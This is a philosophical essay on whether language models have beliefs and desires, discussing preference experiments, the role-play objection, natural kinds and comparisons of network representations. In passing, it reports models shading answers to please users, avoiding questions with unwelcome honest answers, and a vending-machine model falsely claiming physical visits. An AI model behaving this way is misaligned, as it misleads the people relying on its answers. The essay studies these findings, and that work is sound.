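Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system could represent the world well and still have neither beliefs nor desires, if its behaviour were too disorganised to promote any goal. They consider two reasons to think language models are like this.

One objection is that a language model only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models now control robots, and that a model can do many things by producing text anyway. We would not deny that a person had beliefs and desires just because she could act only by typing. They also cite coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test programs, and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work and thinks the fault is in a certain file.

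They see three complications. A user sets the agent's goal, each session usually starts without any memory of the last, and the agent's behaviour reflects a mixture of training and instructions that may not amount to a coherent set of desires. The first two seem less serious than the third. An employee also gets many of her goals from someone else and can still pursue them with determination. Someone who lost her memory every night would still have desires during the day, and agents with memory files, such as the Smallville characters, do not start afresh. But if small changes in wording gave an agent quite different aims, we would have little reason to attribute any one of them to it.

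This instability is the other reason for doubt, and Goldstein and Levinstein think it may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain why the model says different things to different people.

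The second reply needs independent support, because we could explain almost any change of answer by supposing that the model wanted to please and did not mean what it said. To test the reply, we would have to identify in advance what a user wants and predict the model's answer from that. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive overall.

### Do models' preferences guide what they do?

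Several experiments have looked for desires by asking models to choose between outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave seven models many pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another, and asked which they preferred. Zhou and Ackerman used some of the choices to calculate a score for each outcome. The larger the difference between two scores, the more reliably a model chose the outcome with the higher score. The scores correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the remaining choices.

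The choices were therefore coherent, but a developer would not have wanted all of them. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about this work, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists more than Christians.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences could motivate a model. They asked the model for essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in another. Three other language models compared the responses without seeing which outcome had been offered. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt.

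| Difference between the prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

Offering a model an outcome it preferred made no reliable difference to its work on any task. The models could have done better, since a simple plea improved their work. They also took into account what the sponsor would fund, since their work got worse when the cause was harmful.

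This is good evidence that a coherent ranking is not enough for desire. If someone said she longed for a certain charity to get the money but never tried harder when it stood to gain, we would doubt her. Another possible explanation is that the model did not believe the sponsor was real, and so had no reason to make an effort, whatever it wanted. The effect of harmful causes does not rule this out, since training to avoid harmful requests might produce that effect even if the model thought the competition was fictional.

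Other studies have found preferences that do affect behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their pattern of refusals, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models worked on a task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. Persistence is closer to what we expect of a desire than a stated preference is, and this result makes it hard to claim that preferences never affect effort.

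Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models choose between two tasks and then made them start the one they chose, instead of offering hypothetical rewards. Models were more likely to choose the shorter of two versions when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This held even when the two kinds of task needed the same amount of text. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

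More capable models had more coherent preferences. They were less likely to prefer answering question A to question B, B to C, and C to A. The correlation between capability and the frequency of such cycles was −0.67. This was partly because some weaker models tended to choose an option for its position (first or second), but the correlation was still −0.60 without the six models most biased in this way.

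Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and they have clearly found some. A desire usually involves more than one such disposition. Someone who hates sorting lists will pick the shorter list, but she will also look for a program to do it, ask a colleague to help, or put it off. Choosing between two tasks shows only one of these dispositions. We could look for the others by giving an agent a tedious task and several ways of avoiding it.

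The preferences we infer also depend on which behaviour we use. In the games described in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models without special instructions favoured their own payoff more, and showed less concern for other players and the environment, than their answers in separate preference tests had suggested. But choices in one game helped to predict choices in another. These results suggest that models have fairly stable tendencies in such games, and that asking about them is a poor way to find out what they are.

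### The objection that models only play roles

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then predict what the chatbot will do from the character's beliefs and desires, as we would with a character in a novel, without supposing that anyone has them. They offered this mainly as a useful way of talking. A stronger version holds that the beliefs and desires are merely fictional.

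The idea explains some strange behaviour well. Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes a version of Claude that ran a vending machine in Anthropic's offices, claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claude had no body, and nothing else it could do matched what it said, so it is much easier to suppose that it was continuing a story about a shopkeeper than that it wanted to wear a tie.

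Shevlin objects that fiction normally has a real mind behind it. A character in an improvised play sounds angry because an actor intends him to. If a language model has no mental states, there is no actor, and we need another explanation of why we can predict its character so well. One possible explanation is that training on human writing is enough to produce a convincing character without an author. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but less so for current assistants, which keep a consistent character while searching the web, analysing pictures and responding to what they find.

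This shows that something must keep the character consistent, but not that this something is an actor with beliefs of its own. Training might have produced a system that reliably behaves like one character and has no views apart from that character's. On a dispositional account, that could be enough for belief*. An actor who plays a doctor stops treating patients when the play ends, which is how we know he was acting. A model that always gave the same diagnosis, acted on it and corrected it when test results contradicted it would show no behaviour outside the role that we could contrast with it.

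The objection is therefore strongest when a model easily switches roles. If a few friendly messages can get a model that defended a round earth to say the earth is flat, both claims seem to be only part of a role. The objection is weakest when the same estimate guides many kinds of decision, as in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. A representationalist would still want to know whether the model represents what is true separately from what its character thinks, and behaviour alone can't establish that.

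### Model, conversation or persona

If there is a believer, it could be the trained model, whose weights are used in millions of conversations. It could be the model together with the text of one conversation, which Smolin and Wilder call an instance. Or it could be a persona, a character that the model takes on in many conversations but not all.

Smolin and Wilder's main results give some support to the view that the trained model is the believer. Each of the 16 questions came with a full description of the case, so the model did not need to see its other answers. If its answers agree without its seeing the others, the agreement must come from the weights and the description.

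They also tested how much a particular line of reasoning adds. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about how likely something was, such as a certain player being a werewolf. Each model reasoned about each case five times, differently each time. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability. With 30 cases in each domain, this gave 750 answers per model and domain.

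Suppose two pieces of reasoning about the same player led to these answers, with two continuations each instead of five:

- 0.2 and 0.4 after one, with an average of 0.3;
- 0.4 and 0.6 after the other, with an average of 0.5.

The overall average is 0.4, and the average squared distance from it is 0.02. The averages for the two pieces of reasoning are each 0.1 away from 0.4, and squaring that distance gives 0.01. So half of the variation comes from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing, and the other half from differences among continuations of the same piece. In the real data, Smolin and Wilder typically found that about half of the variation came from the piece of reasoning.

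For each case, they then asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, presumably because the same weights produced both. But predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when all the answers followed the same piece.

So instances of one model start with similar beliefs about a case and come to differ as they reason. This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation has its own agent, but doesn't require us to accept it. If we could return a juror to the start of her deliberations several times, she might also reach different verdicts, and we would not conclude that she was several people. But a model's instances can exist at the same time. One may be fairly sure that a player is a werewolf while another is fairly sure that he isn't, so treating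 the trained model as the believer is as hard here as it was with the Smallville characters.

The answer may also depend on the belief. The cases in this experiment were uncertain, so reasoning could change the estimate. If every instance thinks that Paris is the capital of France, it is reasonable to attribute the belief to the trained model. A suspicion about one player in one game belongs more naturally to the instance that formed it.

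What makes an instance distinctive might even belong partly to the text. An instance that continues a piece of reasoning has that reasoning in its context. We could give the same text to a different model and ask it the same 16 questions. If its answers matched the original instance's just as closely, the written reasoning would explain most of what made that instance distinctive. If they did not, the weights would also be affecting how a model understands the reasoning.

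Desires seem easier to attribute to a persona, because a short instruction can change them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* used descriptions of personas to give models different priorities, then predicted a model's choices in one game from its choices in another, without using the description. The persona's priorities therefore carried over between games, although the same trained model could have quite different priorities under another description. A preference that appears under every persona, as the dislike of tedious tasks might, would be a better candidate for a desire of the model itself.

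## Whether believers form a natural kind (1974–2026)

A language model that passes a fair test for belief may have little else in common with a person who passes it. Smolin and Wilder found that the best models did well on their test, but they warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence by the same mechanisms as people. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributing some mental states to language models and compares these models with animals. We can say that a dog wants to go out without supposing that its desire works exactly like ours.

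### The empirical bet

To win the empirical bet, someone has to find a property, call it G, that believers of different architecture share and that meets three conditions:

1. A system could in principle pass the test without having G.
2. Within each architecture, systems that pass have G much more often than systems that fail.
3. The same reason explains this in every architecture.

Suppose the test checks whether a system's answers and actions fit together, and G is the habit of giving too much weight to the evidence that comes first. A system could pass without this habit, so G meets the first condition. But if every language model had the habit, including those too inconsistent to pass, the habit would be a feature of language models in general. And if people had it because they get tired, while models had it because of how attention handles long texts, the resemblance would be a coincidence,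 and we would have no reason to expect the habit in a believer of some third design.

Posłajko's *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* contrasts valves with predators. Both are defined by what they do, but predators also seem to resemble one another in many ways the definition leaves out, whereas valves do not. Believers could be like either, and there are two further possibilities.

| Outcome | Comparison | What one believer would teach us about another |
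|---|---|---|
| One rich kind | Predators | A good deal, even if the two have different architectures |
| A useful category with nothing further in common | Valves | Only that it does what the test requires |
| Several kinds under one name | Jade, which is two different minerals | A good deal if both belong to the same kind, and little otherwise |
| No kind | The "choleric" people of old medicine, whose supposed traits did not really go together | Almost nothing: a system that passed one part of the test might well fail the rest |

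Philosophers disagree even about whether human believers form a natural kind. Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo suspect that human belief comes in several varieties. Jenson, in *The Belief Illusion* (2015), argued that cognitive scientists should drop the category of belief. As Hensel summarises the reasoning in *Troubles With the Natural-Kind Approach*, a scientifically useful notion of belief requires a single inner representation to guide both what someone says and what she does, and it requires most of her beliefs to be consistent. Jenson thought it implausible, given the evidence, that any inner states have both properties.

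### Fodor on different realisers and common laws

In 1974 Fodor gave a reason to think that things with very different physical make-ups can obey the same laws. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but different amounts of silver, people spend the one with less silver and keep the other. Money can be metal, paper, strings of shells or a signature on a cheque. A physicist would find nothing interesting in common among these, yet economists can state laws about money.

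Fodor thought psychology could work in the same way. Suppose there is a law that seeing something put away (S₁) leads to believing that it is there (S₂). In a person, a brain state, P₁, realises S₁ and causes another, Q₁, which realises S₂. In a robot, a circuit state, P₂, realises S₁ and causes another, Q₂, which realises S₂. Physical laws connect P₁ with Q₁ and P₂ with Q₂, though no single physical law covers both. This also explains why psychological laws have exceptions. Some third state, perhaps in someone very drunk, might realise S₁ without causing any state that realises S₂.

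Fodor's argument shows that people and robots *could* obey common psychological laws, so a difference in architecture alone does not show that they fail to form a natural kind. But the argument gives no particular reason to expect common laws.

### Lycan on what "belief" points to

Lycan, who expected a mature psychology to reveal what beliefs are, was more optimistic. In 1988 he wrote that the ordinary word "belief" "points dimly toward a natural kind". He had in mind a popular theory about words such as "gold", which held that the word always referred to whatever had the same underlying nature as the samples people first called gold. People could therefore be wrong about nearly all of gold's properties and still be talking about gold.

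Hensel sets out the resulting argument that beliefs are probably real, however badly folk psychology describes them. Its premises are that "belief" is a natural-kind term, that such a term can refer to its kind even if most of what people say about that kind is false, and that natural kinds are real divisions in the world.

The first premise assumes much of what the bet is about. It also leaves unclear which kind "belief" would refer to, because one sample belongs to many kinds. Sydney's belief about the beer is an information-bearing state, but it is also a mammalian brain state and a human memory. If "belief" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as states like hers, we still have to decide which of these natures counts. A network's states might count as beliefs if the kind is information-bearing states, but they could not if it is mammalian brain states or human memories.

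Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini notice a similar difficulty for psychofunctionalists, who leave it to scientific psychology to identify the role that defines belief. Psychofunctionalists may refuse to attribute beliefs to language agents because these agents are so unlike us inside. On Lycan's view, too, a network that behaved just like a believer might resemble one only as fool's gold resembles gold. Any member of the kind would then have its further properties, and the bet would be about whether anything with a different architecture is a member.

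### Kim's argument from jade

A word introduced by pointing at samples doesn't always pick out one kind. In the nineteenth century, chemists found that jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different compositions. Jaegwon Kim used this discovery to argue against Fodor in 1992.

Suppose we measure fifty pieces of jade that all happen to be jadeite, and find that each is about 3.3 times as dense as water. If the next piece is nephrite, it will be closer to 3.0 times as dense as water. Our measurements support a generalisation about jadeite, and we would be wrong to extend it to all jade.

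Kim argued that the same would be true of a mental state with very different realisers. If one type of brain state realises belief in humans, and other types of state realise it in Martians and machines, then to have a belief is to be in one or another of these states. Such a list supports generalisations no better than "jadeite or nephrite" does. He also held that when a physical state realises a mental state on some occasion, the mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state. Scientists group things by their causal powers, so if the realisers differ in these, the beliefs belong to different kinds. Psychology would divide into a human psychology, a Martian psychology and so on.

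This is a problem for anyone who expects believers to have deeply different architectures but many common laws. It is less of a problem for a modest version of the bet, because states can differ in most of their causal powers and share a few. Paper money burns and silver doesn't, but a shopkeeper will accept either. Kim's principle allows this, but it implies that believers of different designs will have common laws only where their realisers share some causal power, and we would need to know why they should share any.

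### The replies of Fodor and Block

Fodor replied in 1997 that jade is a bad comparison, because "jade" is just a name for either of two minerals, whereas belief is a single functional property that many states can realise. He thought it was up to scientists to discover whether there are laws about such a property, and that they had discovered plenty of laws that hold across very different mechanisms. He admitted that he didn't know why so many different mechanisms behave alike on a larger scale.

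In the same year, Ned Block suggested an explanation that he called the Disney principle. The laws of nature limit the ways of doing a job, so things that do it may have to share other properties as well. In Disney films teacups think and talk, but in reality anything that can think needs more structure than a teacup. Natural selection and human design can also produce similarities among things made from different materials, but Block pointed out that they do so only in properties that affect how well those things function.

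Eyes illustrate both the explanation and its limit. Humans and octopuses descend from a common ancestor without such complex eyes, yet both have a lens, because an eye needs some way of focusing light to form a bright, sharp image. The human eye also has a blind spot where nerve fibres pass through the retina, but the octopus eye has none because its fibres run behind the retina. A biologist who had studied only human eyes would be right to expect a lens in an octopus but wrong to expect a blind spot.

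Even jade fits Block's point. Its two minerals are both unusually tough, and people carved axes from them for that toughness.

Some properties of believers are probably like the lens. Anything that answers as many questions as a good language model has to reuse stored information, because a lookup table would be impossibly large. A purely behavioural test doesn't check for this reuse, so it slightly supports the bet. Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs* mentions similar theoretical results, according to which agents that perform well enough across varied environments and goals must keep track of certain features of how those environments work. These results concern what information an agent needs, not how it stores that information or what mistakes it makes.

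Many of the best-known findings about human belief seem to reflect how humans work rather than how any believer must work. Festinger and Carlsmith's participants talked themselves into liking a dull task, and it is hard to see why every believer would have to do that. But some human errors may result from a shortcut that any believer with limited time and memory would need.

### Boyd's clusters and Khalidi's causes

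Few categories outside physics and chemistry are as tidy as gold, and two philosophers have proposed looser standards.

Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Most robins have a red breast, a certain song and a certain way of nesting. A robin without the red breast is still a robin, and some birds may be hard to classify. Interbreeding and natural selection explain why the properties go together so reliably.

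Human beliefs might form such a cluster. People typically acquire them from perception or from what others say, draw conclusions from them, act on them and assert them. The mechanism would presumably lie in how the brain stores and uses information, but Hensel thinks it would be hard at present to find specific mechanisms for psychological categories.

The task is even harder for believers of different architectures, because whether they share a mechanism depends on how we describe it. If we describe it as changes at synapses in the hippocampus, no language model has it. People and networks both have it if we describe it as adjusting stored information in response to errors, but then a spam filter has it too. A defender of one rich kind needs a description broad enough to include networks and specific enough to explain why the properties of belief stay together.

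On Muhammad Ali Khalidi's account, a natural kind needs only some properties whose joint presence causes others, and no mechanism has to hold the cluster together. Kinds meet this standard to different degrees, depending on how many further properties are caused, how wide a range of conditions they occur in and how reliably they occur. In practice, the test is whether the category is projectable, meaning that it supports surprising generalisations that keep holding up.

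If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right about the laws that govern belief change, human belief is a fairly good candidate for a natural kind. Believers could form a kind that includes both people and networks only if generalisations of that sort held for both. Khalidi's reference to causes matters here, since a language model might have some human habit merely because it learned to write as people do. The generalisation "believers have this habit" would then be true of people and of the model, but the features that make the model a believer would not cause the habit.

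### Posłajko: beliefs that exist but are not real

In his 2024 book *Unreal Beliefs*, Krzysztof Posłajko argued that beliefs exist but are not real. He sets different standards for the two, and the standard for existence is easy to meet. If Sydney says there is beer in the fridge, goes there when she wants one and would be surprised to find none, then she believes there is beer in the fridge, so at least one belief exists.

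Posłajko holds that beliefs are real only if they form a reasonably natural category. He adapted this idea from David Lewis, who distinguished properties that mark objective similarities from arbitrary groupings and allowed for degrees in between. Posłajko finds insufficient evidence that believers are objectively similar, that their beliefs help to cause what they do, or that we can explain beliefs by something more basic. For instance, cognitive scientists have no agreed criteria for detecting beliefs and use the category for many different purposes, which suggests to him that several mechanisms share one label. He concludes that betting against realism "is the safer option".

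He compares believers to heads of state. Many people are heads of state, and diplomats have good reasons to use the category. But some heads of state are nearly dictators while others only perform ceremonies, and nobody seems to have discovered anything surprising that is true of them all.

*Unreal Beliefs* (2025), a journal issue about the book, contains ten papers by critics and Posłajko's answer to them. One critic, Amir Horowitz, objected that the book's standard excludes functional categories from the start. Posłajko replied with his contrast between valves and predators, arguing that a functional category can be natural if its members share enough beyond their function. He accepts that future evidence might show that believers do.

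Valves may be a little more interesting than he suggests. A fluid loses some pressure as it flows through a valve, whether the valve is in a heart or a water pump, and this isn't part of the definition of a valve. On the Disney principle, we should expect a few such facts about almost any functional category, so valves and predators differ in degree.

Posłajko also puts the burden of proof on the realist, which is more reasonable for human belief than for belief in general. Psychologists have studied human beliefs for decades, so a shortage of good generalisations about them would count against the realist, but they have had much less time to compare people with artificial systems that can pass a serious test.

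#### Does the concept support predictions?

In *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, Zawidzki finds it hard to explain why people would rely so heavily on the concept of belief if it supported no surprising predictions. A detective who tricks a suspect into incriminating himself, for example, has to keep track of what the suspect believes. Zawidzki adds that money is no easier to define in physical terms than belief, yet most people would accept money as a kind.

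Posłajko answers that our success in predicting one another may come from unconscious processes that don't use the concept of belief. He also thinks a single belief tells us very little about what someone will do. In an example he borrows from Crispin Wright, someone who believes the sea is cold may refuse to bathe or happily plunge in, depending on whether he likes cold water.

The example is a good reason to doubt that people who believe the sea is cold form a kind, but a weaker reason to doubt that believers in general do, which is what the empirical bet is about. The man who stays on the beach and the man who plunges in are both doing what makes sense given what they believe and want. Every believer could fit that pattern even if we could predict nothing from any one belief alone.

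Piotr Kozak, another critic, argued that norms of reasoning can change how we reason only if our beliefs about those norms have effects. Posłajko replied that people pick up habits of reasoning without deciding to, and that criticism from others gradually changes those habits. Neural networks make this reply more credible, because training can improve a network's reasoning without first giving it any belief about logic.

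### Kinds that evolution or society maintains

Zawidzki agrees that neuroscientists may never find a mechanism that corresponds neatly to belief. But Boyd's account doesn't require the mechanism to be inside the head, and Zawidzki proposes two outside it.

One is natural selection. Dennett had argued that evolution tends to produce well-designed creatures, which is why the intentional stance works on them. The rules of good reasoning need not be written in an animal's brain, any more than the principles of aerodynamics are in a bird's wing. A chess program is predictable in a similar way because of its programmers' work. Zawidzki concedes that selection does not always find the best design, and that people don't think about evolution when they say what someone believes.

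This may satisfy Boyd, but it gives less support to the empirical bet. If the test for belief is whether we can predict a creature by assuming it is rational, selection explains why so many animals pass. But selection would give them further properties in common only where, as Block pointed out, those properties helped them function.

Zawidzki's other mechanism is social and comes from Robert Brandom's account of assertion. Someone who asserts that Cleveland is north of Columbus commits herself to Columbus being south of Cleveland, and other people will hold her to it. Zawidzki suggests that to believe something is to occupy a very specific social role, which a community maintains much as it maintains the role of a mother. When a friend tells us that a team will lose and then bets on it to win, we can ask her to explain herself or change her bet, rather than conclude that we were wrong about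 what she believes. By contrast, if we guess that someone has COVID and the test is negative, we withdraw the guess.

Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, also looks for the kind in social life, but he starts from the people who attribute beliefs. In his example, Alicja says that Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. Their brains may have nothing relevant in common, but both act, think and feel in ways that fit Alicja's picture of someone with that belief, so she can predict that they will be disappointed if Poland doesn't qualify. People also imitate, teach and correct one another, which makes them easier to predict. Posłajko replies that an attribution can be true without supporting many predictions, as when we say that someone is a head of state. He also thinks the role of believing something is thin, because we tolerate so much deviation from it.

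Zawidzki's social proposal is also limited as a theory of believers in general. Dogs and young infants make no assertions and take on no commitments of Brandom's sort, so the kind would include only language users, no matter how strongly the behaviour of other creatures suggested that they had beliefs too.

### Does belief need to be a natural kind?

Hensel doubts that asking about natural kinds settles anything. When a claim about beliefs proves false, a realist can drop it and say we have learned something about the kind. When critics argued that there might be no sentences in the head, some realists replied that beliefs need not be sentences. When critics argued that people's beliefs are inconsistent, others replied that the brain stores beliefs in separate fragments. After enough such replies, the claim that beliefs are real commits its defenders to so little that it is hardly worth disputing.

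Hensel also objects to the standards themselves. Accounts that require sharp boundaries and a single hierarchy of kinds exclude respectable scientific categories such as acids and species. Boyd's and Khalidi's accounts include these, but Hensel thinks they can't separate real divisions in nature from groupings that people merely find useful. The choleric personality, for example, belonged to a theory that dominated medicine from about the second century to the seventeenth, and it yielded many predictions that seemed successful at the time. Argon, which hardly reacts with anything, might support fewer, though nobody actually counts the generalisations on each side.

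Hensel recommends discussing belief together with the particular psychological laws supposed to govern it. This suits the empirical bet, because someone who thinks that all believers cling to their first impressions can test people and networks for that habit without first deciding whether beliefs are "real". Posłajko responds by keeping the two properties that made belief interesting, having propositional content and causing behaviour, and asking whether any kind that includes both is projectable.

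The question may also have different answers in different fields. Magnus (2018) argues that a category is a natural kind only relative to a domain of enquiry. Jade is a poor category for a mineralogist, but it might be a good one for an archaeologist who studies stone axes. Likewise, belief could be a natural kind in human psychology but not in a science that covers people, octopuses and language models.

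Schwitzgebel doesn't think belief needs to be a natural kind. He regards everyday categories like fish as real enough, even though a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a trout. He thinks scientists who investigate the architecture beneath our beliefs are studying humans or mammals, and that a general account of belief shouldn't depend on what they find. If he is right, networks could have beliefs even if the bet is lost. But calling a network a believer would then justify only the expectations already in the stereotype for belief.

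Posłajko shares much of this superficial approach but would require more of a believer. He imagines a cross between a chatbot and a robotic vacuum cleaner, which can answer questions and use the answers to pursue aims that someone else gave it. He doubts that it is a true believer, because it has no independent motives or plans. A test like his would count fewer systems as believers and leave less to discover about them, since they would all have motives and plans by definition.

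### Does training do the work of natural selection?

Dennett wrote of "self-designing systems" that discover good rules as they settle into their patterns of activity, which could describe a network in training as well as an evolving species. Evolution works on populations through inheritance and random variation, while backpropagation calculates how to change each weight in a single network. This difference hardly matters for Block's purposes, since in both cases a property can persist because of what it contributes to performance. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models also fare well under several theories of representation, including teleosemantic theories, which explain what a state represents by the function it has acquired.

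What counts as good performance matters more. Evolution preserves what helps animals survive and breed, and the first stage of a language model's training preserves what helps it predict text. These demands overlap. An animal needs to keep track of where things are, and a model that does so will better predict a story in which someone moves them. But an animal that mistakes a lion for a rock may die, whereas a model that predicts a popular falsehood has predicted correctly if the text's author believed it. Later training on people's rankings also rewards answers that people like, which are not always right.

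Training on human writing also creates an exception to the limit that Block described. If a habit of thought, like the blind spot, does people no good, we have no reason to expect selection to produce it in other believers. But if the habit shows in what people write, it is useful to a network trained on their writing, because reproducing the habit helps the network predict the text.

Language models may therefore resemble people in ways that an intelligent octopus would not. Even a strong, reliable resemblance of this kind would fail the third condition of the bet, because it would come from exposure to human text. Researchers could separate the two explanations by studying agents that learn only by acting in a simulated world and never encounter human writing. If those agents passed a test for belief and also had the habit, imitation could not be the whole explanation.

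### Can a network hold social commitments?

On Brandom's account, as Zawidzki presents it, people have the commitments that others take them to have. A community could then give a chatbot commitments just by treating it as bound by what it asserts. But this wouldn't make the chatbot any more predictable, and Zawidzki's argument depends on the community's attitudes shaping those the community holds responsible.

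Training on human rankings does some of this shaping. If raters mark down answers that contradict each other, the trained model should contradict itself less. Users can do a little more within a conversation by pointing out that the model has denied something that follows from its earlier claim. A capable model will often then withdraw either the claim or the denial. Sokol and colleagues argued models out of believing that the earth is round. Those models defended their claims poorly, but withdrawing a claim that one can't defend is also part of the practice.

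The case is weaker once the conversation ends. A person who keeps contradicting herself gets a reputation for it, and she usually remembers what she has said and to whom. A model with no memory of earlier conversations can't recognise a past assertion as its own unless someone shows it the record. Agents with memory files are better able to do this. The Smallville character who invited her neighbours to a party had a record of the invitations, and the neighbours could have complained if she hadn't held the party.

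Even then, people may not hold the agent itself responsible. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, the passenger will demand the money from the airline. That could change as agents act independently for longer periods. A network that kept track of its assertions and answered for them would arguably belong to Zawidzki's social kind. The kind would then include that network and human adults but not dogs, although a dog's brain is far more like ours than any language model is.

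## Comparing believers across architectures (1998–2026)

Winning the empirical bet requires comparing systems of different design, which we can't do unit by unit. A person has billions of neurons and a small network may have three hidden units, so no part of one corresponds to a particular part of the other. In the 1990s philosophers argued about whether such systems could share any mental content at all. Their argument produced a method closely related to one that researchers now apply to models with billions of weights.

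### Position in a space of activity

After attacking folk psychology, Paul Churchland developed a theory of what networks represent. A pattern of activity over a network's hidden units is a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Churchland proposed that neighbouring points have similar meanings. In a network that recognises faces, for example, similar faces would produce neighbouring points.

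Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness makes sense only within a single space. If one network has three hidden units and another has five, there is no distance between a point in the first network's space and a point in the second's. People also differ in how many neurons they have and how these are connected. So on Churchland's theory, it seemed that Sydney and her neighbour could never both believe there is beer in the fridge, because they could not share the concept of beer.

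Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, gave the example of two people whose concepts of Nebraska are alike, except that one thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's semantic space has a dimension that the second's lacks. Churchland's theory needs a rule for how much this difference matters, and Fodor and Lepore could not find one in his work.

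In 1998, Churchland responded by comparing relative positions instead of absolute ones. He now held that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other meaningful points in the same space and on its causal relations to the outside world. Two networks could then share contents if their points formed the same shape, even if the networks had different numbers of units.

### Comparing distances

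Churchland took the method from Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?* Suppose a network with one hidden unit responds to three items with activities of 0, 1 and 3. The distances between the first and second items, the second and third, and the first and third are then 1, 2 and 3. A second network, with two hidden units, responds to the same items with (0, 0), (2, 0) and roughly (3.25, 3.80), so the corresponding distances are 2, 4 and 5. We can't compare the points directly because the networks have different numbers of hidden units, so we compare the two lists of distances.

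The values in the first list differ from their average by −1, 0 and 1, and those in the second by about −1.67, 0.33 and 1.33. Multiplying the matching differences and adding the results gives 3. The squared differences add up to 2 for the first list and about 4.67 for the second, so the correlation is 3 / √(2 × 4.67), or about 0.98. Rotating, reflecting or enlarging either set of points would not change the correlation.

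Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the senses of different species. Three encodings used readings of the light at 12 wavelengths, written as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity over several units. The fourth gave each sample only its serial number in a list sorted by colour. For each encoding they trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting from different random weights.

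| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Different encodings of the wavelength readings | above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units (second experiment) | 0.934 on average |
| Wavelength readings and serial numbers (second experiment) | about 0.3 |

The number of units hardly mattered. The evidence about different senses is weakened by the fact that the three encodings of the wavelength readings were already similar before training. The decimals and the bumps correlated almost perfectly, and the binary digits correlated with each at about 0.6. Only the serial numbers were really a different sense, and agreement for them was poor in the second experiment.

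Laakso and Cottrell attributed the low figure to shorter training, and their later work fits that explanation. According to Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), their longer article of 2000 compared the rank order of the distances and found close agreement between all the networks with at least three hidden units. But Shea also cites work by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task seemed to arrive at different arrangements.

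### Does the same shape mean the same thing?

Three towns on a road could have the same distances between them (1, 2 and 3) as three colours. We know the networks' points stood for colours only because colour samples produced them. Fodor and Lepore therefore accused Churchland of confusing a space whose dimensions are neurons with one whose dimensions are properties such as hardness or weight. A way of matching brain states can't be assumed to match meanings until someone shows that matched states have the same meaning.

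They also doubted that a partial match would be enough. Suppose two people agree about how hard, heavy and dark rocks are, but one of them thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on three dimensions, but it is not clear that the concepts are similar.

Churchland's second condition, about causes, helps with the towns and the colours, but Calvo Garzon (1999) argued in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* that it is not enough. He adapted a puzzle of W. V. Quine's, in which a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. In his version, one network is trained on sentences about white rabbits and white cats, and another on sentences about white 99-per-cent portions of rabbits and of cats. "White" bears the same relation to the other words in both, so the two networks should form the same shape. Causes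 can't distinguish them either, because anything that puts a rabbit in view also puts 99 per cent of a rabbit in view.

This argument is hard to refute, but it applies equally to people. If nothing about Sydney's neighbour settles whether he thinks about rabbits or large portions of them, and we still say he has beliefs about rabbits, we can hardly use the same argument to deny such beliefs to a network.

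Shea defended a more modest version of Churchland's view. In his theory, clusters of nearby points carry content. Two networks that learned from the same samples and give the same answers can have clusters with the same contents, even if the clusters are arranged differently. So for such networks, a high correlation is enough to show shared content, but a low one doesn't rule it out.

A further objection, from Fodor and Lepore, is that similar contents are not enough for psychological explanation. A woman who wants a diamond will not settle for something very like a diamond, and her desire and belief can produce action together only if they concern the same thing.

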